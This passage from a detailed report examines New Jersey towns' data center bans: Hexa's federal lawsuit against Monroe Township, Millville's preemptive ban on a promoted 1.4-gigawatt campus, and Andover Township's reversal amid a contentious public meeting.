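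The township argues that a policy reversal, public opposition and a disagreement over completeness fall far short of this standard, and it is very likely right. Hexa alleges that officials gave in to angry residents, but many people would consider responding to residents part of representative government.

Hexa also has to show that the township took away a property interest. It owns the land and has preliminary approval for two warehouses there, but it never had approval for a data center. A similar issue contributed to a developer's defeat in Tennessee, where a federal judge dismissed its challenge to a data center moratorium. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, the judge found the developer inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was asserting. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the developer could refile.

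### The Contract Clause

The U.S. Constitution prohibits states and their towns from passing laws that impair the obligation of contracts. New Jersey's constitution has a similar clause, and Hexa sued under both. A plaintiff has to show that it had a contract and that the new law substantially impaired it. A judge then considers whether the government had a good enough reason for the law.

Gelfand argues that Hexa has not identified any contract that promised it a data center. Hexa's redevelopment plan is not a contract, because the council adopted it by ordinance and can amend it the same way. A signed redevelopment agreement that promised a data center would be a contract.

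Hexa seems to have hoped for another kind of contract, a long-term agreement to make payments in lieu of taxes (PILOT), but hoping for one did not create one. The second plaintiff's name includes the words "urban renewal," which state law requires of any company that wants such an agreement.

### The claims under state law

Hexa's state claims look stronger, and Maley's wish to have a court hear them first suggests that he agrees.

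New Jersey judges presume that a zoning ordinance is valid. To overturn it, a challenger has to show that it is arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable, for example because it has no sensible connection with the purposes of zoning. Maley told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Monroe's ban followed a trend and that "nobody is giving any testimonial, any scientific reasons for the good of the community."

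The text of the ban gives him some support. The council wrote that it had "reviewed the nature and operational characteristics of Data Centers", but it named no study, expert or site visit. McKillop considers Monroe and Andover most vulnerable because officials in both towns developed reasonable standards, then dropped them for a total ban after the public objected. He advises towns to put their planning reasons on the record.

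Gelfand answers, correctly, that a town may amend its zoning in response to public objections. Residents' complaints about noise or industrial equipment near their homes are themselves planning reasons. Courts also don't demand much explanation from elected legislators, and the ban seems more likely than not to survive on this point.

Maley made much the same criticism of a data center ban in Collingswood, the Camden County borough where he sits on the board of commissioners. The board considered the ban on the day he asked Kiel to return the case. Maley called it "a ban of reaction" and suggested waiting six months while the borough's planner studied possible standards. Two residents asked about his work for Hexa. The borough's lawyer found no reason to disqualify him, but Maley abstained, and the other two commissioners passed the ban.

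Hexa also argues that parts of Monroe's ban are ultra vires, meaning beyond the township's legal powers. The clause that makes it a violation to apply for a data center is the obvious one to challenge, but a judge could strike it down without allowing Hexa to build.

#### Notice

According to Hexa, the township failed to give the notice required by sections 40:55D-62.1 and 40:55D-15 of the Municipal Land Use Law. A change of classification entitles nearby owners to individual notice. Monroe banned one use, data centers, in all its districts without redrawing any of them, so a judge would have to decide whether the ban was such a change. The repeal needed less notice because it amended a redevelopment plan.

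Hexa can hardly claim that the ban surprised it, since it filed its data center application the day the council introduced the ordinance. Still, a defect in notice could invalidate an ordinance even if the objector knew about the meeting. The council could then send the correct notices and readopt the ban a few weeks later. But if a judge threw out both ordinances, data centers would again be a permitted use on Hexa's land in the meantime, and Hexa could submit a complete application before the council voted.

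#### Unfair dealing

The claims that best fit Hexa's story are fundamental fairness and "square corners". Under the square corners doctrine, New Jersey courts expect public bodies to deal honestly with the people they govern and not to exploit procedure to gain an advantage over them. The related doctrine of fundamental fairness lets judges block oppressive government action even when no specific constitutional provision applies.

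Hexa can support its account almost entirely with the township's own actions. They include the council's 2025 decision to permit data centers and the planning board's unanimous vote, the day before the ban took effect, to declare the application incomplete.

A judge may well view this unfavorably. But the township never promised Hexa it would adopt the standards, and residents who had not paid attention to the redevelopment plan in 2025 were entitled to object in 2026. The remedy is also unclear, because fairness to a developer does not normally require a town to keep its zoning unchanged.

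Hexa would help its case by showing what it spent on the data center while the township was still encouraging the project, because that spending could make it more sympathetic. Its public complaints have concerned what it stands to lose. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a state judge exempted a developer from a one-year moratorium after the developer had spent $11 million planning a 750-megawatt data center, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. A New Jersey judge would not have to follow that decision.

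### Which rules applied on April 8

Hexa could win even if the ban stands, by persuading a court that the ban came too late to apply to its project.

Before 2011, New Jersey judged a development by the rules in force when the board made its decision, so a town could change its zoning during the hearings and then deny the application. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the review and approval of applications for development* (2010) replaced this with the time-of-application rule that Hexa relies on. Under that rule, the regulations that apply are those in force on the "date of submission of an application for development".

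Hexa filed two weeks before the council adopted the repeal and the ban, so based on the dates alone, it would have the right to a review under the old rules.

The Legislature made an exception for later ordinances "relating to health and public safety", and the township might try to use it. Monroe's council wrote that its ban would protect public health, safety and welfare. But towns put this phrase in all kinds of zoning ordinances, and if it were enough to qualify for the exception, the time-of-application rule would protect almost no one. The council's specific findings are mostly about size, equipment and the character of the area. The finding about noise is the one that most plausibly relates to health.

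A much bigger problem for Hexa is what counts as an application. The leading case is *Dunbar Homes v. Zoning Board of Adjustment of the Township of Franklin*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided unanimously on June 20, 2018. Its facts are close to Hexa's. Franklin Township introduced an ordinance to stop allowing garden apartments on Dunbar's land. Dunbar hurried to prepare an application for apartments and filed it one day before the township adopted the ordinance.

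Dunbar's application lacked the correct fee, the required number of copies of the plans and drainage report, and a sealed survey, according to Day Pitney's *New Jersey Supreme Court Upholds Appellate Division Decision* (2018). The trial judge still ruled for Dunbar, finding that the board had enough material to begin a meaningful review. The appellate court called that test "fatally imprecise", and the Supreme Court agreed. It held that an applicant gets the protection of the old rules only if it submits the application form and every document that the town's ordinance or checklist requires.

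Under *Dunbar*, the question is what Hexa submitted, not whether the board declared the application complete. The planning board's motives on May 12 therefore matter little if a required document really was missing. The decision also makes it hard to dismiss a missing document as a technicality, because Dunbar lost over items it could probably have supplied in a few days.

The court left developers some protection. A town cannot call an application incomplete because it wants errors corrected or wants extra information that its ordinance does not mention. An applicant may also ask the board to waive a document that is not pertinent. If the rest of the application is complete, the request provisionally keeps it under the old rules. If the board refuses, a judge can overturn the refusal only if it was arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable.

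Developers' lawyers dislike the result. Day Pitney compared it to "the proverbial fox guarding the hen house", since a town writes the checklist and then decides whether the developer has met it. Gibbons Law Alert's *An Application for Development Must Include All Checklist Items* notes that earlier versions of the bill referred to a "complete application for development" and that the Legislature dropped the word "complete". Gibbons argued the case for the state bar association, which supported Dunbar. Its point about what legislators intended is reasonable, but a New Jersey trial judge cannot overrule the state's Supreme Court, and a federal judge has to follow that court on questions of state law.

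If Hexa won its argument about timing, the planning board would have to review a data center under the March 2025 plan, without the withdrawn draft's limits on noise and water use. The ban would remain in force for everyone else, and Hexa would still need site plan approval.

### The missing Pinelands certificate

The dispute concerns the Certificate of Filing that Hexa did not obtain for the data center. Under New Jersey Pinelands Commission rules, a developer must complete an application with the Commission before filing anything with the town. The Commission's executive director issues the certificate after finding the application complete.

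The township says the planning board could not declare the application complete without a new certificate, and McKillop thinks this argument could apply to seven of the twenty counts.

The rules partly support Hexa's reply that its warehouse certificate was enough. They require a town to notify the Commission of "any change to any application" that a developer has already filed, and to send the revised plans with the certificate's number, so the Commission evidently expected projects to change after it had issued a certificate. The certificate is also less than an approval, because its warnings of conflicts with Pinelands standards are only guidance and the Commission can review the project again after the town gives preliminary approval.

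But replacing a warehouse with a data center is a very large change. The notice to the Commission must describe the "uses and intensity of uses proposed", and both would change. If a certificate covered any later use of the same buildings, the town and the Commission would learn very little from it about water or power use.

Hexa might have a narrower argument under *Dunbar*, which concerned documents that a town's own ordinance requires. The certificate requirement comes from a state regulation. Hexa could argue that it became entitled to the old rules on April 8, even though the board could not yet declare the application complete, but only if Monroe's code and checklist do not mention the certificate. A waiver would probably not have solved the problem, because a planning board can waive its own checklist requirements but not a state regulation.

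On the main question, the Commission agrees with the township that Hexa needs an amended certificate to replace its approved plan with a 1-million-square-foot data center and a 500,000-square-foot warehouse. Hexa appealed at the end of June, according to Grace, in a proceeding separate from the federal lawsuit. The appeal may matter more than the constitutional claims. A win for Hexa would remove the township's best defense of the finding that Hexa's April 8 application was incomplete, while a loss would make it very hard for Hexa to convince any judge that the application was complete.

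### What the $300 million represents

In each of the twenty counts, Hexa seeks more than $300 million for the loss of the property's use as a data center, plus fees and costs. All the counts concern the same loss, so the amounts do not add up to a $6 billion claim. "It's the loss of the value of the project," said Maley, who described the figure as the product of "real, actual commercial realities".

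Hexa is seeking about 60 times the $5 million for which it obtained the land in 2022. Most of the claim must therefore be for the expected value of an unbuilt data center. To recover that value, Hexa would have to show that Monroe's unlawful conduct, rather than some other obstacle, prevented the project. The company had no site plan approval for a data center and, according to Tech Justice Law, no tenant for the building. It would also have needed a very large supply of electricity. Hexa can still build its warehouses, so a court would have to subtract the value of the land with warehouses on it from any damages.

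A defense lawyer could also use the size of the claim against Hexa's equal protection argument. Hexa says that a data center is much like a warehouse, but it values the difference between them at hundreds of millions of dollars. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because buildings with similar effects on their neighbors can earn very different rents.

An award anywhere near $300 million seems unlikely, but the figure may still influence other councils, which have to consider the cost of defending a lawsuit and a small chance of a ruinous judgment. McKillop, whose firm advises both developers and towns, tells municipalities to evaluate that risk before they adopt a ban.

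### The case in December 2026

As of early August, Kiel had not acted on either side's letters, and Maley expected that a decision could take a while. The November 10 brief is the latest known filing. As of early December, no ruling on remand or dismissal was publicly known, nor was the outcome of Hexa's appeal over the Pinelands certificate.

The ban therefore remains in force. Sandra Graise, the township's solicitor, said in July that Monroe would defend the case "vigorously and zealously". Maley said Hexa was at a standstill but still wanted to complete the project.

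## Millville: the ban and the proposed 1.4-gigawatt campus

Millville's Board of Commissioners banned data centers on May 19, 2026, before anyone had applied to build one in the city. In Monroe, Hexa owned the land and had a redevelopment plan that permitted data centers, but A1 Data Center, the promoter in Millville, had only a website and a press release. News outlets still reported that the ban had stopped a campus of 2.6 million square feet and 1.4 gigawatts, which one headline called the largest facility ever proposed in New Jersey.

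### What A1 Data Center advertised

A1 Data Center (2026) announced its plans on April 11. It wanted to turn an abandoned glass factory into a campus for AI and cloud computing, in an industrial zone that it said had no housing nearby. Online promotions called the project the "Millville Energy & Data Center Campus". Its website, which New Jersey 101.5 described as speculative, advertised 66 acres, up to 2.9 million square feet of space and multi-story buildings up to 150 feet tall. Monroe's withdrawn draft would have allowed buildings up to 60 feet tall.

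The press release gives the campus's power as one gigawatt, not 1.4. A1 planned a 100-megawatt substation that it could expand tenfold, and on-site turbines that would burn "cleaner, recycled gas sources". It said wind, solar and geothermal energy would contribute, and that surplus power would go to the grid and help lower local bills. It did not explain what recycled gas was, or whether one gigawatt was what the campus would generate or what it would use. Renewable energy on the site could have supplied very little of that gigawatt. Solar panels covering all 66 acres would produce roughly 10 megawatts in full sun, or about 1%.

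A1 also promised to pump contaminated water out of the site, treat it and return it to aquifers and waterways. A five-acre pond would collect rainwater for cooling. South Jersey gets about 45 inches of rain a year, so even if the pond caught all the rain that fell on the 66 acres, it would collect only about 80 million gallons a year. Carmona (2026) reports in *Millville bans data centers, killing largest proposed facility in New Jersey history* that cooling would take billions of gallons of water a year, but gives no source. If that figure is roughly right, A1 would have needed a much larger supply than the pond.

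The location was the best part of the proposal. People in Monroe objected to a data center on farmland and close to homes. Neither objection applies to an old factory in an industrial zone, if A1 described the surroundings accurately.

It is much less clear who was behind the project. A1 named only a spokesperson, Jennifer Lleras. It did not identify an owner, investor, builder or tenant, give a cost or opening date, or say whether it owned the factory or had an option to buy it. The company did not immediately respond to a reporter for Business Insider's *New Jersey City at Center of AI Data Center Boom* (2026). Developers often keep their tenants secret at an early stage, so these gaps do not prove that the project was not real. But A1's description of itself emphasizes "scalable power capacity" and "rapid deployment", and reads more like an advertisement to data center operators than a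 plan for a building. A1 may have been looking for a company to take over the site.

### Whether it was the largest

According to Carmona's headline, the campus was the largest facility ever proposed in New Jersey, but in the article he claims only that it was the largest project ever blocked there. Inaganti and Walsh (2026), in *Data center of 2.6M square feet blocked by Millville ban*, attribute the latter claim to the project's opponents. Business Insider called the campus "one of the largest" proposals in the state's history.

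The headline may well be correct if measured by advertised power. One gigawatt is more than three times the 300 megawatts expected at the data center in neighboring Vineland, and 1.4 gigawatts is almost five times as much. Inaganti and Walsh trace the higher figure to a social media post by opponents, who said it would be enough for more than a million homes. The opponents may have taken it from another A1 promotion. Carmona adds that the campus would have drawn all of this power from the grid, which conflicts with A1's plan for its own turbines. These figures come from advertising. A company can advertise a gigawatt without a gas contract, an agreement with a utility or a customer, and A1 announced none of these.

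The floor area is even less certain. The usual figure for Millville is 2.6 million square feet, but New Jersey 101.5 gives the same figure for the expanded Vineland data center. The two sites are less than five miles apart, according to the Greater Millville Chamber of Commerce's *Government Affairs Committee Monthly Policy & Legislative Update* (2026), so a reporter could easily have confused them. The Chamber puts Vineland at between 718,000 and 2.6 million square feet. The lower figure matches the Vineland Planning Board's *Notice of Special Meeting* (2026), which lists data center buildings of 129,622 and 587,980 square feet, plus a separate building for power generation.

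A simpler explanation for the Millville figures is probably that someone converted the site's acreage into square feet and presented the result as building space. Business Insider describes the site as "over 60 acres". An acre is 43,560 square feet, so 60 acres is 2.61 million square feet and 66 acres is 2.87 million, which match the two published floor areas. If the figures do describe the land, nobody had designed a building of 2.6 million square feet, and the number is useless for comparing the campus with Vineland or with Hexa's 1.1-million-square-foot warehouse.

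"Killed" is also too strong. City officials confirmed to New Jersey 101.5 that A1 never submitted a plan, so the planning board had nothing to reject or approve. The ban stopped A1, or anyone who bought the site from it, from applying for a data center as a permitted use. Business Insider's prediction that the project was now "unlikely to happen" is fair, although the project was probably unlikely before the vote too.

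### From the first draft to the vote

Most of the public detail about the commission's meetings comes from Citizen Portal, a website that publishes AI-generated summaries and warns that they contain mistakes. Its quotations may not be exact, and it may have misspelled some names.

Mayor Dan Dixon was working on a ban at least four weeks before A1 issued its press release. According to Citizen Portal's *Millville to consider ordinance limiting large data centers* (2026), published on March 14, he told the commission that lawyers were reviewing a "data center prohibition ordinance". A resident asked how the city would define a data center, saying that people were worried about very large projects and that a smaller, well-run facility might bring jobs and tax revenue. Dixon and other commissioners replied that the draft would define exactly what the city wanted to prohibit.

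The ordinance had its first reading on April 7. Citizen Portal's *Millville approves routine ordinances, contracts and community events* (2026) describes the meeting as mostly routine. Dixon explained his reasons in a Facebook video the same day. He was worried about water, pollution and noise, and about electricity and gas bills if one site used more power than "an entire two or three cities".

After the vote, Dixon told New Jersey 101.5 that the city had been proactive and had not responded to any specific proposal. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the ban came after promotions for the 66-acre campus had circulated online. These accounts could both be true, since Dixon had no application in front of him and had a draft before A1's announcement. But opponents say they campaigned against the project for months, so the promotions were probably online well before April 11, and it would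 be surprising if he had not heard of them. He also had a legal reason to describe the ban as general. Hexa has accused Monroe of hostility toward its data center, and that accusation is harder to make against a city that says it had no particular developer in mind.

He was probably also thinking of neighboring Vineland, where Millville's residents could see a data center being built. New Jersey 101.5 called that data center a driving force behind the wave of bans.

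The time-of-application rule that Hexa relies on also gives towns a reason to act before a developer applies. David Fleisher, the mayor of Cherry Hill, gave this as his reason for a ban there, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that once a developer has applied, "legally it might be too late".

#### The public comments

The April 7 meeting drew speakers on both sides, according to Citizen Portal's *Millville moves to ban data centers amid heated public comments* (2026). Supporters of the ban talked about water, noise and health, and said data centers hired few local people. One supporter, a 17-year-old, cited facilities that he said used millions of gallons of water a day. Another resident worried that the draft was too weak because she saw no specific language about new construction.

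Tom McGinty, a longtime resident, opposed the ban, arguing that it would lead to lawsuits and deprive the city of jobs and "ratables", the New Jersey term for taxable property. Paul Porreca, a local real estate broker, suggested making data centers a conditional use instead, which would allow them only if the applicant met standards set in advance for noise, water and other effects.

Porreca's proposal was the most serious alternative the commission received. It would have let the city accept a quiet data center with its own water supply and refuse a bad one. It would also have required the city to write standards for a technology it had no experience with and approve any developer who met them. Monroe had tried something similar in its withdrawn draft.

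The commission also voted that evening to change the timeline of a redevelopment project by a company called CRP, and a resident asked about the power needs of its second phase. There is no evidence that CRP planned a data center. A legal notice in The Daily Journal describes warehouses and distribution centers, which the redevelopment plan permits. But the question was reasonable, because Monroe's mayor had announced three weeks earlier that he would take data centers out of a warehouse developer's plan.

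#### The planning board and the final vote

The planning board voted 8 to 1 that the ordinance was consistent with the city's master plan, according to Citizen Portal's *Millville mayor presses for ban on data centers* (2026), which covers a May 1 meeting. The dissenting member may have disagreed only about the master plan, so the vote is weak evidence that anyone on the board wanted data centers.

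On May 1 Dixon argued against data centers in more detail. He said that developers usually ask for long tax abatements, which can cancel out the revenue a city expects, and that a typical data center employs only a few dozen people once construction is over. He also said that ratepayers could end up paying for upgrades to the electric grid unless the law prevented it. His argument about taxes is a little incomplete, because Millville could have allowed data centers and refused to grant them abatements.

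One resident asked for a permanent ban. The city solicitor replied that "forever is a mighty long time". The commission could still make a ban difficult to reverse, for example by tying it to the master plan. The commissioners discussed how other towns had handled this and put off the vote.

A few days later Steve Sola, a local broadcaster, asked them to consider the benefits. According to Citizen Portal's *City meeting draws mixed public views on nearby data center development* (2026), he relayed an anonymous software developer's view that a project of this size could bring "tens of millions of dollars per year" to the city, along with skilled jobs and new fiber and power lines. Sola said the amount would depend on the terms of any PILOT. It is hard to give the estimate much weight, because it came from an unnamed person whose expertise was in software, and the campus had no announced cost,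 tenant or tax agreement.

The commission adopted the ban on May 19. The vote was unanimous, according to Jersey Digs' *New Jersey Communities Are Moving to Ban Massive Data Centers*. The commission's five members are Dixon, Richard Kott, Sherman Taylor, Carole Cossaboon and Marissa Ranello, so the count was 5 to 0 if all of them attended. No commissioner is known to have spoken in favor of the A1 project.

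### The ordinance

The City of Millville's *General Legislation* lists the ban, Ordinance 48-2026, as an amendment to Chapter 30 of the city code, which contains the land use and development regulations. New Jersey 101.5 says the ordinance amended the master plan. This is probably a mistake, because in New Jersey the planning board adopts the master plan, and Millville's board had just compared the ordinance with that plan.

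In their findings, the commissioners wrote that large data centers have "extremely high electrical power consumption" and need so much cooling that they use excessive amounts of water. They also cited heat, noise from large equipment, other environmental effects, and "limited local employment opportunities relative to the land consumption required". They concluded that data centers were "incompatible with the City's land use planning objectives, infrastructure capacity, and community character" and would harm public health, safety and welfare.

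These findings are blunter than Monroe's, which did not mention water. Millville's commissioners put power and water first, which matches what residents had told them but gives a challenger more to dispute. An operator with a sealed cooling system could argue that the water finding is false for its building. The jobs finding is harder to dispute because even the industry's supporters rarely claim that a data center employs many people per acre.

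Reports differ on whether the ban covers every data center. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a ban on "large-scale" data centers, while Carmona calls the ban complete and New Jersey 101.5 refers to "any data centers". The ban probably covers all of them, because the commissioners used "large-scale" when they described the problem, but their conclusion is about data centers in general. It therefore seems to rule out the small facilities that a resident asked about in March. Like the model ordinance, Millville's ban is broader than the findings behind it.

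The ordinance also defines warehouses, fulfillment centers and telecommunications facilities. New Jersey 101.5 reports that the purpose was to close loopholes that developers have used around the country. A developer could call a building full of servers a warehouse because it stores data, or a telecommunications facility because it sends data over a network. If the code doesn't define those terms, a zoning officer or a judge has to decide what they mean. A definition that limits warehouses to storing physical goods would exclude a data center.

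Monroe dealt with the same problem by prohibiting anything "substantially similar" to a data center. That phrase covers labels nobody has thought of yet, but it could leave owners unsure how similar a use must be to be prohibited. Millville's definitions are more predictable but could miss a label that is not on the list. The definition of telecommunications facilities also needs care, because federal law does not let a city ban cell phone service by refusing to allow antennas.

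### The Climate Revolution Action Network

CRAN, the Generation Z group that had also met with Monroe's mayor, ran the best-known campaign against the Millville project. Ben Dziobek directs CRAN, and Kayleigh Henry, its ecology director, spoke for the group after the vote.

CRAN organizes in one town at a time. Carmona reports that its organizers spent months in Millville, where they held public workshops, trained residents to speak at meetings and filled the commission's chambers with hundreds of opponents. They brought together teenage climate activists and families who had farmed in the area for generations. CRAN also publicized the project and its 1.4-gigawatt figure on social media. In other towns, it has worked directly with officials. Knapp (2026) reports that it helped Neptune Township with the ordinance the township passed in July. Her figure for the number of towns with bans is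 CRAN's own count.

Sustain SJ, which had lobbied Monroe's officials, also spoke at Millville's meetings. Rhiannon Clark, a member who lives in Millville and attended the May 19 meeting, told Inaganti and Walsh that the result was "a huge relief".

Henry said that young people and farmers had worked together "to stop Big Tech from taking advantage of our community". Business Insider, Carmona, and Inaganti and Walsh all quoted her statement, which CRAN had sent in a press release. Carmona's article, which gives the group the most credit, quotes nobody else. The coverage is therefore good evidence of what CRAN says it did, but much weaker evidence that the campaign changed the outcome.

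The record of the meetings suggests that CRAN played a smaller role. Dixon had lawyers working on a prohibition by mid-March, and on April 7 he said that the commission had been "very consistent" about wanting one. Monroe's council had voted to allow data centers, then reversed itself within days of an angry meeting. No such vote has been reported in Millville, and there is no sign that CRAN had to persuade any of the commissioners.

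CRAN may have had influence earlier, before the first draft. If it began organizing in January or February, residents it had trained could have helped prompt Dixon to ask for an ordinance. It could also have mattered in May, when the commission, which had heard proposals for something milder than a ban, postponed its vote, because a full room makes it harder for elected officials to settle for conditions on noise and water. Millville would probably have passed some kind of ban without CRAN, but perhaps later or with an exception for small facilities. The group did more to publicize the ban than to get it passed, and it immediately used the publicity to campaign for a statewide moratorium.

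### No known lawsuit

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against Millville over the ban was publicly known. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck reviewed New Jersey's data center disputes on August 7 and singled out the proceedings in Vineland and the litigation in Monroe.

The usual deadline for challenging Millville's ban in court passed in early July. New Jersey's court rules generally give a challenger 45 days to contest a local government's decision, although a judge can allow more time in the interest of justice. Hexa sued Monroe on the 44th day after the council's vote.

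A1 would have had a much weaker case than Hexa. It had no application that the old zoning could protect, no approvals and no history of encouragement from the city, so Hexa's claims about timing and unfair dealing would not help it. A1 would also have had to tell a court who owned the land and who was paying for the project.

A landowner in Millville could, however, argue more strongly than Hexa that the commissioners failed to consider how suitable each district was. If a data center belongs anywhere in Millville, it is probably on the site of a derelict factory in an industrial zone, and the city banned it there too. The commissioners could reply that a gigawatt campus strains the city's power and water wherever it stands, and that the planning board reviewed and supported the ban. A judge would probably accept that reply, at least for a very large project.

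McGinty's warning about lawsuits has therefore not come true in Millville so far, but officials elsewhere still use the argument. *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (Hayes, 2026) reports that in November the mayor of Mount Laurel, in Burlington County, called a proposed ban there "irresponsible" because it could lead developers to sue. The risk seems to depend heavily on timing. Monroe passed its ban after inviting a developer in, while Millville passed one against a company that had not yet filed any documents with the city.

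## Andover Township: reversal, viral videos and a lawsuit

Andover Township, a rural community of about 6,000 people in Sussex County, changed its zoning to allow data centers and then banned them, as Monroe had done. As in Millville, nobody had yet applied to build one. National Land Developers, a company from Media, Pennsylvania, had discussed a data center with the township, and it sued six weeks after the ban passed on May 28, 2026.

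### The airport site and the Route 206 zone

The company wanted to build at 248 Stickles Pond Road, near Route 206. Newton Airport operated there until 2013, and the land later became a junkyard, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey Town to Ban All Data Centers After Chaotic Meeting* (2026). News reports give the size as 97 acres or "over 90", but Andover Township's *Ordinance No. 2024-06* (2024) lists the lot at 86.84 acres. The larger figures may include neighboring land.

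The lot is a small part of an 812-acre area along the two roads that the Township Committee, Andover's governing body, designated in September 2021 as in need of redevelopment. The committee adopted the Route 206 Redevelopment Plan for the area in June 2022. InsiderNJ's *AI Data Center Sparks Sussex Collision* mistakenly refers to the data center site as "the 812-acre parcel", which is more than nine times its actual size.

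On July 18, 2024, the committee added a matching district, the Route 206 Economic Development Zone, to the ordinary zoning code. Its permitted uses included hotels, shopping centers and warehouses, but not data centers. Buildings could be three stories or 50 feet tall and stand as close as 10 feet to a side property line. That year the owner of the airport site applied to build a 650,000-square-foot warehouse with 130 loading bays, New Jersey 101.5 (2026) reported, and the Land Use Board, Andover's planning board, approved it.

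Mayor Tom Walsh said a developer came to the township after that approval and suggested a data center instead. Township Journal (2026) dates National Land Developers' interest in a data center there to 2022. The company may have had the idea for two years or more before raising it with the township.

The Andover Township committee introduced *Ordinance No. 2025-15* (2025) on August 7, 2025, and adopted it on September 18. The ordinance added data centers to the zone's permitted uses and allowed electrical substations to serve them. It set no limits on electricity, water or noise. Its introduction also names "Utility Services" as a new permitted use, but the committee left that out of the list of permitted uses, apparently by mistake.

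The existing limits on building size would have restricted a developer very little. The 2024 rules let buildings cover half of a lot. On the airport site, that is about 1.9 million square feet of ground, nearly three times the floor area of the approved warehouse. Parking, drainage and state environmental rules would have reduced that area, but probably not enough to prevent a very large data center.

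The 2025 ordinance also may not have worked. When the committee created the zone in 2024, it specified that the redevelopment plan would override the zone wherever the state's Department of Community Affairs had approved the redevelopment area. The 2025 ordinance amended the zone but did not mention amending the plan. If the plan governs the airport site, the committee may have needed to amend it too. In its lawsuit, National Land Developers describes the ordinance as an amendment to the redevelopment plan, and the township is not known to have disputed this.

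In December 2025, Andover HPC Development, formed to develop data centers for high-performance computing, registered in New Jersey with the Stickles Pond Road property as its address. Walsh told Township Journal that the company in line to build was New York Digital Investment Group, a financial firm best known for its bitcoin business. It is unclear how these two companies were connected with National Land Developers.

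In April 2026 the committee raised the height limit for data centers from 50 feet to 65 but lowered the maximum number of stories from three to two, which suited a building with very high ceilings. Government Technology reported that hundreds of residents packed the meeting. Action Network's *Stop the Andover Data Center*, a letter from opponents, dates the change to April 16, six days before Monroe adopted its ban.

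On May 7 the committee introduced another ordinance to add standards for data centers in the zone. By then data centers had been a permitted use for more than seven months. If a developer had filed a complete application during that time, the Land Use Board would generally have had to review it without the new standards, under the same time-of-application rule that Hexa relies on in Monroe.

### The offer of $5 million a year

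Walsh said a data center could bring the township $5 million a year for 30 years under a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT). That is about 170 times the roughly $29,000 a year the site brings in now.

The sum comes to more than $800 a year for each resident. Walsh had earlier given a range of $4.5 million to $5.2 million. That is between 39% and 46% of the township's $11.4 million budget, though Government Technology described it as nearly one-third.

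But the estimate was based on very little. "No formal plans were drawn up," Walsh told Township Journal on May 11. Two days earlier, he and Deputy Mayor Krista Gilchrist had said in a joint public statement that the committee had made no deals or agreements with any developer about a data center. Without a building design, a construction cost or a financial agreement, nobody could calculate a PILOT with much confidence. The statement also did not promise steady revenue for 30 years. New Jersey 101.5 summarized its estimate as up to $5 million a year "at least for the first several years". If the payment fell by half after ten years, for example, the 30-year total would be $100 million.

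The $29,000 is also a poor baseline. The owner pays so little because the site has a farmland assessment, which taxes land on its value for farming. Any large building would end that assessment. The approved warehouse is a fairer comparison, although no estimate of its taxes is public. If the township assessed the warehouse at $100 per square foot and the combined tax rate were 2.5%, both round guesses, the bill would be about $1.6 million a year. A data center paying $5 million would bring in about three times as much.

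The township's own budget would still have gained far more from the data center, because the township would have kept nearly all of a long-term PILOT but only a share of the warehouse's property tax. Walsh said the township could have set aside $500,000 a year for the school district's capital projects. That would have been a tenth of the PILOT payment, and a later committee could have ended the contribution unless a binding agreement required it.

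Walsh and Gilchrist also called a data center a "less intensive development" than the warehouse. They were probably right about truck traffic, given the warehouse's 130 loading bays, but almost certainly wrong about electricity. They pointed out that New Jersey already had more than 80 data centers, in places such as Mahwah, West Windsor and Edison, but this could offer residents little reassurance when nobody had said how big Andover's would be or how much power it would use.

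### The meeting of May 7

About 300 people came to the May 7 meeting at the Hillside Barn and to a cookout and information session held the same evening by the Sussex Visibility Brigade, a local advocacy group. The group, the New Jersey Democratic Socialists of America and CRAN opposed the data center and complained that the township had not been open about its plans. Walsh answered that the committee had taken its earlier votes at public meetings, a defense similar to the one Monroe's mayor had made.

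During the public comments, police removed a man from Butler, a borough in neighboring Morris County. Andover's police chief, Eric Danielson, gave the fullest account of the incident to Township Journal. He said the man had used his three minutes and came up again after another member of the public offered him theirs. The township refused at first, but he eventually spoke again. According to Danielson, the man then began to yell obscenities, someone asked for his removal, and he ignored repeated requests to go outside. When two officers began to escort him out, he put his feet up on the door frame for leverage, and one officer used what Danielson called a "tactical takedown".

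Several people filmed the struggle and posted it online. New Jersey 101.5 (2026) describes videos in which the man tussles with two officers near an open exit door until one of them pushes him to the ground. The videos also show the other officer, Walsh's son, taking off his name tag and waving it at a phone camera.

Birdie Green, a co-founder of the Sussex Visibility Brigade, agreed that the man had used coarse language toward the mayor and committee. She said he "was not a physical threat to anyone" and that officers threw him down for exercising his First Amendment rights. The man did not live in Andover, although Green and some news reports called him a resident.

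The accounts agree on most of the sequence but differ over whether the man resisted at the door and whether the officers needed to put him on the floor. The detail about feet on the door frame comes only from Danielson; New Jersey 101.5's description does not mention it. A public body may limit speaking time and remove someone who keeps disrupting a meeting, but it may not remove someone for his opinion. The township's decision to end the man's turn may therefore have been lawful even if the officers used too much force a minute later.

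Walsh, whose son was one of the officers, said that the police "showed great restraint all night", Common Dreams reported, and Gilchrist said that people were wrongfully vilifying them.

Danielson said that as of Monday, May 11, police had not arrested or charged the man and that an investigation into the incident was still open. He did not say whether the investigation concerned the man's conduct, the officers' or both.

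#### Who was in the crowd

Walsh estimated that 40% of the people at the meeting came from outside Andover. He said that the heated ones "were pretty much from out of town" and that many people had supported the idea of a data center.

Even by his own estimate, local turnout was high. If the estimate is right and about 300 people attended, some 180 residents came out on a weeknight, or about 3% of the township's population. Few local zoning votes attract that many. The estimate is a guess, though, and he had a reason to make the opposition look less local. Still, the groups against the data center had invited supporters from around the region, and the man police removed was from outside the township.

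#### The clip of a cheering crowd

A second video from Andover, with nearly 700,000 views, shows residents at a packed meeting standing and applauding. Ben Dziobek, CRAN's director, posted it on May 29, announcing that Andover had canceled the project and passed a "complete ban". *New Jersey Township Enacts Full Data Center Ban After Community Pushback* (Tahleel, 2026) reproduces the post.

The clip most likely shows the May 28 meeting, when the committee adopted the ban, because Dziobek posted it as breaking news the next day. It could also be footage from May 12, when the committee introduced the ban in front of opponents who had planned a celebration. It almost certainly does not show the May 7 meeting, when the committee was still writing rules for data centers. The word "cancels" overstates what happened, since no developer had submitted a project.

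### The mayor's reversal

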